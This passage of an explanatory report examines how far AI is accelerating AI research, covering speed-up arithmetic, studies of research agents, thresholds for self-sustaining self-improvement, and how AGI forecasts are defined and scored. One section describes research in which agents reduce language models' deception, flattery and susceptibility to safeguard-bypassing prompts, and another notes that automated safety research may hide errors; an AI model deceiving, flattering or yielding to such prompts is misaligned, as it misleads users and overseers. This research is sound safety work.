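The companies report all of this about themselves, and they have reasons both to impress investors and to reassure regulators. Outsiders have checked some of the reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed Anthropic's February risk report, which covered models up to Opus 4.6. METR pointed out that staff surveys about AI's usefulness are hard to calibrate, and it thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

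### From saved time to faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes a share *s* of that time free while everything else takes as long as before. The project now takes 100 × (1 − *s*) days, so the speed-up is

1 / (1 − s).

If automation saved 26 per cent of the time research takes, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Saving half the time would double the speed, and saving 80 per cent would make research five times as fast. The last few tasks to be automated would add the most speed. Going from zero to 10 per cent of time saved adds only 11 per cent to the speed, but going from 80 to 90 per cent doubles it.

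Anthropic's figures are also 26 and 80 per cent, but neither is *s*. A person still supervises the tasks that Claude "leads", so those tasks take some of the person's time. A share of the work may also differ from a share of the time, because one task may take an hour and another a month. And Claude may speed up work that it doesn't lead.

The true speed-up could be above or below 1.35. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of research time, and supervising Claude takes a fifth as long as doing them did. Then *s* is 0.26 × 0.8, or 0.21, and the speed-up is 1.26. If the tasks on which Claude only collaborates used to take another 64 per cent of the time, and they also now take a fifth less time, *s* rises by 0.13 and the speed-up becomes 1.5.

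The share of merged code is even further from *s*. If researchers spent 30 per cent of their time writing code and Claude took over 80 per cent of that, *s* would be 0.24 before subtracting the time they now spend reviewing Claude's code.

The formula also assumes that researchers do the same work as before, only faster, but they may try things they would never have had time for. OpenAI found that it was running more experiments per researcher, though it noted that its computing power had also grown.

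The number of chips a laboratory has can limit how many of those experiments it runs. Suppose it has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, but its staff can prepare only 80. If AI helps them prepare 400, the laboratory can run only 25 per cent more experiments than before, even though it has prepared five times as many. The extra preparation may still help, because the staff can choose the best 100 from a longer list, but how much it helps depends on how well they choose.

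### Research problems with and without a score

AI systems are already good at some research problems where a benchmark can score each attempt. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested agents on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts meant to bypass safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without reducing the model's general capabilities.

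The agents' best methods substantially reduced the bad behaviour. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't worked on, to audits in which a model holds longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents'. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help.

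The comparison gives the agents an advantage because it sets their strongest methods against "one-shot" methods that people devised in a working day. Researchers with weeks to refine their ideas might have done better. But the results on held-out tests suggest that the agents' methods do more than raise scores on the tests used to develop them.

Automated research can stall even on scored problems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, but the returns on further spending diminished much more slowly. The agents may have found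 the easy improvements quickly and then been unable to find harder ones.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on problems that have no score. It took research questions from two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use, separate credit for experiments and full access to the web to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded its papers as conference reviewers would.

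They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing broken machines, running hundreds of experiments and compiling finished papers, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the ones the authors had started with.

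The agents ran into trouble when experiments failed. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and dropped them within ten hours. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The one working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap."

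Both agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults the human experts later found. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

A rerun of the data-table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software produced most of the same faults, so the first harness probably didn't cause them. Sol did find a real dataset to work with, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

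Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research, and newer models have come out since. They don't know how much progress at the leading laboratories depends on open-ended questions like these.

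Still, the agents' main failure matters for the third route. They failed to work out what to try next from a few ambiguous results, which takes the kind of learning that a department-store buyer needs and that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test. If finding a better learner takes this ability, AI systems may need to become somewhat better learners themselves before they can find one. Until then, people could decide what to try next, as they do now at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the research would go only as fast as they could make those decisions.

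On some research tasks, there is also no one who can reliably tell good work from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such tasks could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The argument concerns AI safety research, but a claim to have found a better learning method could be wrong in the same way, for instance if the test tasks were less new to the model than everyone believed.

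### When improvement feeds on itself

Even a modest speed-up could become a large one if better models made research faster and faster research produced still better models. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would keep research accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power.

One way to measure AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into a single score, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Another measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, which goes up when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, training a model as good as GPT-2 took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019.

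The condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI gain from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. They set the gain from better algorithms at 6.5 because a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points whenever its training computation grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation. The middle quantity then has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point has to make AI research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

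At that threshold, a one-point improvement raises research productivity by 15 per cent. This eventually makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds roughly one more point, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Below the threshold, each gain is smaller than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current value by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period had not established that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI gave no gain in the earlier period and the staff's estimate is right, productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, or about 9 per cent a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15 per cent a point, it would have risen more than ninefold.

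Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress isn't currently sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback has been getting stronger. One sign is that the share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months.

At 9 per cent a point, the loop would still turn a one-point improvement into about 2.3 points, because the first point would lead to another 0.56, then 0.32 and so on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold with a quantity like the reproduction number of a disease, which determines whether each improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one. It adds that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that a system can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate. Rapid progress on a benchmark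 therefore doesn't show whether a system has crossed the threshold.

The conclusion also depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it increases tenfold. The table shows how their result changes if only that number changes, and if AI has made researchers twice rather than four times as productive. A METR survey of technical workers, which they also cite, produced estimates of 1.4 to 2 times.

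| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain if AI made researchers 4 times as productive | Gain if 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 times | 7% | 9% | 4% |

With tenfold growth and a fourfold gain, the loop would already be self-sustaining. Both figures are the more generous estimates, and research effort may be growing faster than the model assumes, which would raise the threshold again. But the calculation can't rule out that the threshold is close. Before these figures existed, experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025.

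Even after crossing the threshold, the acceleration might not last. AI might speed up only part of the work, such as rewriting the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already uses 50 per cent of the chips' capacity, perfecting it can at most double the speed. Further progress would then depend on the parts of the work that AI doesn't help with.

### Whether faster research would improve learning

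Automation could also speed up AI research without producing a better learner. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a benchmark, from broad ones that matter across the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. They consider it plausible that research agents will keep making measurable progress on algorithms without finding the breakthroughs that would let models "learn efficiently in new environments."

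Like other scores for finished tasks, the ECI can rise without models getting better at learning. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as filtering training text more carefully or paying for better examples. AI systems may also become good at designing reinforcement learning environments, which would make new skills cheaper to teach without reducing the amount of practice each skill requires.

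Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system trying only to raise a benchmark score might come across an algorithm that learns from little data and keeps updating its weights during use. Laboratories could make this more likely by scoring research agents on learning itself, for example by measuring how much better a system with accumulated experience performs than a copy with its memory wiped. Finding a better learner would then more closely resemble the problems on which agents already beat experienced researchers.

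Automated research would still be slow to test some kinds of learning. A laboratory that used twenty-minute games could run about 26,000 tests a year one after another. If each test lasted six weeks, like the one at the seed merchant's office, it could run fewer than nine. Running twenty at once would raise that to about 170, but faster AI researchers wouldn't shorten the six weeks. A simulated office could shorten them, but somebody would first have to make it realistic enough. Agents under pressure to show results would probably concentrate on learning over minutes, where models are already strong. Experience hasn't yet made research agents much better at this sort of work either. *Continual AutoResearch* found that agents with experience started new problems sooner but finished with similar results.

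Computing power could be a more serious obstacle, because some methods work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability *C* depends on the quality of the algorithms *A* and the training computation *T*:

C = min(A, T) × T.

If *A* is 10 and *T* is 4, capability is 4 × 4, or 16. Doubling *A* changes nothing, because there isn't enough computation to use better algorithms. Doubling *T* raises capability to 64. A laboratory in this position could automate all its researchers and gain very little until it had more chips. Some evidence suggests that real algorithms behave partly like this. Cunningham and colleagues cite one set of estimates in which pretraining algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

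GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples came largely from its size. Researchers who had tested the same design only in small models might have concluded that it learned poorly and abandoned it. If the next improvement in learning also appears only in very large models, each attempt to find it will be expensive, and an automated laboratory will be able to make only a few.

However, researchers may have found so many methods that need large computers because they expected larger computers every year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people or machines with a fixed amount of computing power would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Small runs might be particularly suitable for finding learners that need little data, since processing little data takes little computation.

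Automation could help produce a better learner even if a person, rather than an automated researcher, has the idea behind it. That person could have agents write the code, repair the machines and run a hundred experiments in a month instead of a year. Current systems can already do much of that engineering.

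## How forecasters pose the question and what they predict

Forecasts of AGI range from the next few years to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because each survey or platform sets its own criterion for what counts as AGI. Most of these criteria concern the work machines can do, and only a few forecasts estimate when machines will learn new skills as well as people do.

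### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups estimate when the machines will be feasible, not when employers will adopt them.

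*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 per cent chance by 2047, but full automation of labour (FAOL) didn't reach 50 per cent until 2116. The latest round has the same odd gap. Researchers completed that survey in December 2024 and AI Impacts published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

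| Year of answers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In all three rounds, the 50 per cent date for FAOL was more than half a century later than the one for HLMI, when it should have been no later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. A forecaster should therefore give FAOL at least as high a chance as HLMI by any given year.

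AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But it assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should hold similar opinions on average, and the wording must account for most of the gap. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute. People may think of translating a letter or proving a theorem when they read "every task", and of midwives and head teachers when they read "every occupation". The people who got the occupation question had also just estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have reminded them of difficulties that the other group overlooked.

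The two definitions also differ in whether machines must be able to learn. Human workers learn unfamiliar jobs, so HLMI, read literally, requires machines to do that better too, and without help. FAOL doesn't, because engineers could build a separate machine for each occupation, and none of the machines would have to learn anything after its release. Someone who thinks learning is the hard part should therefore expect FAOL well before HLMI. The respondents as a group put FAOL well after HLMI, so neither date is a good guide to when researchers expect machines to learn as people do.

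The 2042 figure also predates the models released in 2025 and 2026. The respondents answered 21 months before publication, around the time OpenAI announced o3. AI Impacts had emailed 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at those venues.

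### The best professionals in every office job

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, including computer scientists, people who work in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, and members of the public.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for this purpose as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

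- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

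The date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it leaves out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The rough overall chance by 2050 is

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

The same calculation gives a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and a 60 per cent chance by 2065. If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50 per cent in about 2057.

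This is only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. A hypothetical panel of three people shows how much the two results can differ.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Carol | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **16%** |

The medians in the first two columns match the real panel's and multiply to 40 per cent, but when each member's two answers are multiplied, the median for this panel is only 16 per cent. Other combinations of answers could put that median above 40 per cent. To get the right figure, the institute would have to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median.

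A median also doesn't show how much the panel disagrees. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts, across all the questions in the early surveys, came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The choice of experts can matter as much as the definition. HLMI is stricter than the institute's definition because it includes physical work, covers all tasks instead of nine-tenths of them, and requires machines to be cheaper than people instead of letting them cost up to five times as much. HLMI should therefore arrive later. Yet the AI Impacts respondents put it in 2042, eight years before the panel's date for the easier milestone, even though the panel had seen more than a year of further progress.

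The panel is also predicting what its own members will think. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), criticises how the institute reported the answers to another question of this kind. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of that scenario. But if every panelist were certain that 23 per cent of colleagues would choose "rapid," they would all be certain that most would not. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability of a majority. It could still resolve years early or late if the panelists are slow to agree about what they are seeing, as people were about GPT-6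 Astra.

### Metaculus's lists of tests

Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts and update them as news comes in, avoids this problem by specifying tests. One of its questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, a single system has to do four things that the question's author considered easy for a typical college-educated person:

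- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, an award for convincing judges that a program was human
- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, from the images on the screen.

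A second question, about the "first general" system, sets harder conditions. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists most of them. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can exchange text, images and audio. With suitable robot hardware, it has to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It also has to average at least 90 per cent on a large set of exam questions from many fields, and solve at least 90 per cent of interview-style programming problems with its first answer.

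*Montezuma's Revenge* is the only item on either list that limits practice. The 100-hour limit is generous, at 50 times what the professional tester had in DeepMind's Atari comparison, though only about a ninth of what the deep Q-network used on each game. A modern model's pretraining data may also include descriptions of all 24 rooms. The model car item requires instructions that a person could read, but it doesn't limit how many similar model cars developers can use in training.

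Both questions require a single system that can, for example, explain its own answers, so a chess program joined to a translation program wouldn't pass. But the system could still be trained specifically for the tests. Another Effective Altruism Forum post, *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, points out that someone could train GPT-5 further on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be a single network that passed three of the four tests but might be worse than before at everything else.

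Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a market on a similar worry about the harder question. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model could meet the question's criteria even if it can't develop new capabilities for itself. Traders put the chance that the question would prove too weak at 76 per cent, but very few people had traded.

The "first general" question could also resolve without anyone running the tests. Under the terms reproduced on Manifold, it would be enough for the developers to state credibly and confidently that their system could meet all the conditions, or for a three-person committee to decide by majority vote. OpenAI's remarks about Astra in September wouldn't qualify, since Brockman didn't claim that Astra met these conditions.

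On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast was 23 August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the first general one. In October 2025, the medians had been 17 October 2027 and June 2033. Over nine months, the date for the easier milestone moved ten months later, while the date for the harder one moved eight months earlier. The easier milestone may have moved later because some of its tests are out of fashion, which seems more likely than forecasters becoming more pessimistic about SAT mathematics while models were solving research problems. The Loebner Prize has stopped running and laboratories have little reason to demonstrate their systems on Winograd schemas, so a system that could pass might go untested for years.

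### Knowledge work and automated coders

The blogger Scott Alexander uses a simpler condition in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He allows for a further delay before AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives even odds that the delay lasts less than ten years.

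That delay includes the time employers need to train the AI for its particular uses. Under Alexander's definition, AGI can therefore arrive before it has learned any specific job, and slow learning would lengthen the delay without postponing AGI's arrival. But he also lists learning among the reasons AGI might come late, since stored notes might not make up for a lack of continual learning.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on a milestone within AI companies, the automated coder, which it defines as a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a project trying to build AGI. Such a system would be a step toward reaching AGI by automating research. It would be little evidence that AI can learn new skills as well as people do, because the company could retrain it whenever the code changed.

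The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports a date for HLMI, which it defines as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The median forecast among people who had taken part in the project's previous survey was 2030, 12 years earlier than the AI Impacts median for a milestone with the same name. The AI Futures definition leaves out physical tasks, which should make its date earlier. People who volunteer to forecast AI progress for such a group probably also expect faster progress than the average published researcher.

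### Forecasts about learning

A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't show how the forecaster expects it to happen. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the researchers surveyed for it, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder. Sixty per cent thought that at least half the methods in a system with human-like thinking would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and concepts.

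These answers are hard to apply to the systems of late 2026, because "current approaches" has no fixed meaning. A language model that writes and tests a program for each new puzzle is partly a symbolic system. Laboratories have also greatly expanded reinforcement learning since the survey, and respondents might disagree about whether that is more scaling or a new approach.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a newer survey that asked when and how AGI would arrive. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. On that definition, 22.3 per cent said AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and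 19.4 per cent in three to five years. But 52.4 per cent said it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

Those groups must overlap. In total, 66 per cent thought AGI already exists or will within five years, and 52.4 per cent thought a breakthrough was necessary. If everyone answered both questions, at least about 18 per cent held both views (66 + 52.4 − 100). A person can therefore think current methods are inadequate without expecting AGI to be far off. The sample is small, though, and may not represent the field.

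In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking about learning. It asked what share of its expert panel would consider each of seven weaknesses a serious limitation of the best AI systems by the end of 2030. Its *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median answers of 277 experts.

| Possible limitation in 2030 | Predicted share of experts who will call it serious |
|---|---|
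| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% |
| Generalisation | 50% |
| Working in the physical world | 50% |
| Made-up or inaccurate answers | 35% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% |
| Collaboration between systems | 30% |
| Long-term memory | 20% |

The experts thus expected continual learning to be the most serious of the seven problems and memory the least. That fits the later results from *Continual-ARC*, where stored programs saved a great deal on familiar puzzles and almost nothing on new kinds. In their written reasons, many experts called metacognition and continual learning the core unsolved problem, because models can't identify gaps in their knowledge or guide themselves through learning a new skill. One saw no way to fix this with reinforcement learning. But the forecasts for this item varied widely, with the middle half running from 30 to 70 per cent, and none of the figures is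 a probability that the problem will remain.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute also discusses adaptability, or "learning on the job," as one of the obstacles to automating cognitive work, because real work requires taking in so much context.

In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts and invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as people do. For instance, after six months on the job, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. Because he made both forecasts, the four-year gap reflects his expectation that AI will do a complicated piece of office work well before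 it can learn office work in general, rather than a difference between respondents.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was much more optimistic, predicting that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. With the year nearly over, the published evidence doesn't support this prediction, since experience seldom helped the agents in the 2026 memory tests solve new kinds of problems.

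People could disagree about what "satisfactorily" requires. A company that only wanted its assistant to remember a client's preferences might already be satisfied. If the standard is an assistant that improves over months in an ordinary job as a new employee does, no public test has shown one, though a laboratory could have a better method that it hasn't published.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

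Forecasters have often expected AI to take longer to become able to do particular tasks than it did. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023, when AI could arguably already do this, they moved the date to 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports its panel's forecasts of how well AI models will do on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from results that came out soon after the survey closed that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

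In spring 2026 the panel predicted METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The experts didn't expect the horizon to reach eight hours until 2030. Growing from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so even if the horizon doubled only once a year, it would get there in autumn 2027.

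Experts may also have been too cautious about mathematics. In the 2025 survey they gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. About a year later, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof holds up, it would be another case of AI progressing faster than experts expected. That alone wouldn't discredit the forecast, since events with a 10 per cent chance do happen.

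Some forecasts of AI progress have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a group's predictions with the results at the end of that year. The median prediction was about right on two benchmarks, in AI research and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on two more, in computer use and software repair. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. According to Epoch AI, some of them hadn't extrapolated existing trends, and others had expected laboratories to be reluctant to publish high scores in cybersecurity. The AI Futures Project adds that forecasters for 2025 underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue but overestimated public attention to AI.

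This record is a reason to move forecasts about finished work somewhat earlier, especially work that a computer can check, but it is a weaker reason to move forecasts about learning. Developers can give a model unlimited practice in programming, mathematics and short software tasks, so forecasters who underestimated progress there may have underestimated what practice can achieve. Few forecasts about learning have reached their target dates, and Douglas's seems to have been too early.

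### A system that does the work but learns slowly

The differences between the questions would matter if developers built a very capable system that learned slowly. One example would be an office model that is cheap to run and does every office job of 2025 better than nine out of ten professionals, but that developers have to retrain whenever the tax rules change.

| Forecast | Date | Would this model meet the condition? |
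|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts | 2042 | No, since it can't do physical work and is worse than people at learning new tasks |
| FAOL, AI Impacts | 2098 | Not alone, but machines that learn equally slowly could meet it if engineers built one for every physical job too |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | 2050, if before 2100 | Probably |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | August 2028 | Yes, if it also passed the Turing test and learned the Atari game in time |
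| First general AI, Metaculus | October 2032 | Yes, if it could also control a robot and pass the Turing test |
| AGI, Alexander | 2034 | Yes |
| Learning on the job, Patel | 2032 | No |

The dates are medians or even odds, and the Forecasting Research Institute's is conditional.

The institute's definition is the hardest to apply. It limits the cost of running the system but not of training it, so the developers could spend billions on retraining. It also compares the system with how people performed in 2025, before the tax rules changed. Even if a panelist counted work under the new rules, that work would probably fall within the 10 per cent of tasks that the definition lets a system miss.

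But the best accountants of 2025 were good partly because they knew their clients. A panelist who judged the model on prepared case files would see it beat them. If she instead put it in an accounting firm for six months, it might fall behind them on a large share of the work, because it would have to learn which clients always send their receipts late and which have changed banks. The definition doesn't specify which comparison to make, so panelists could disagree about whether the same model met the definition.
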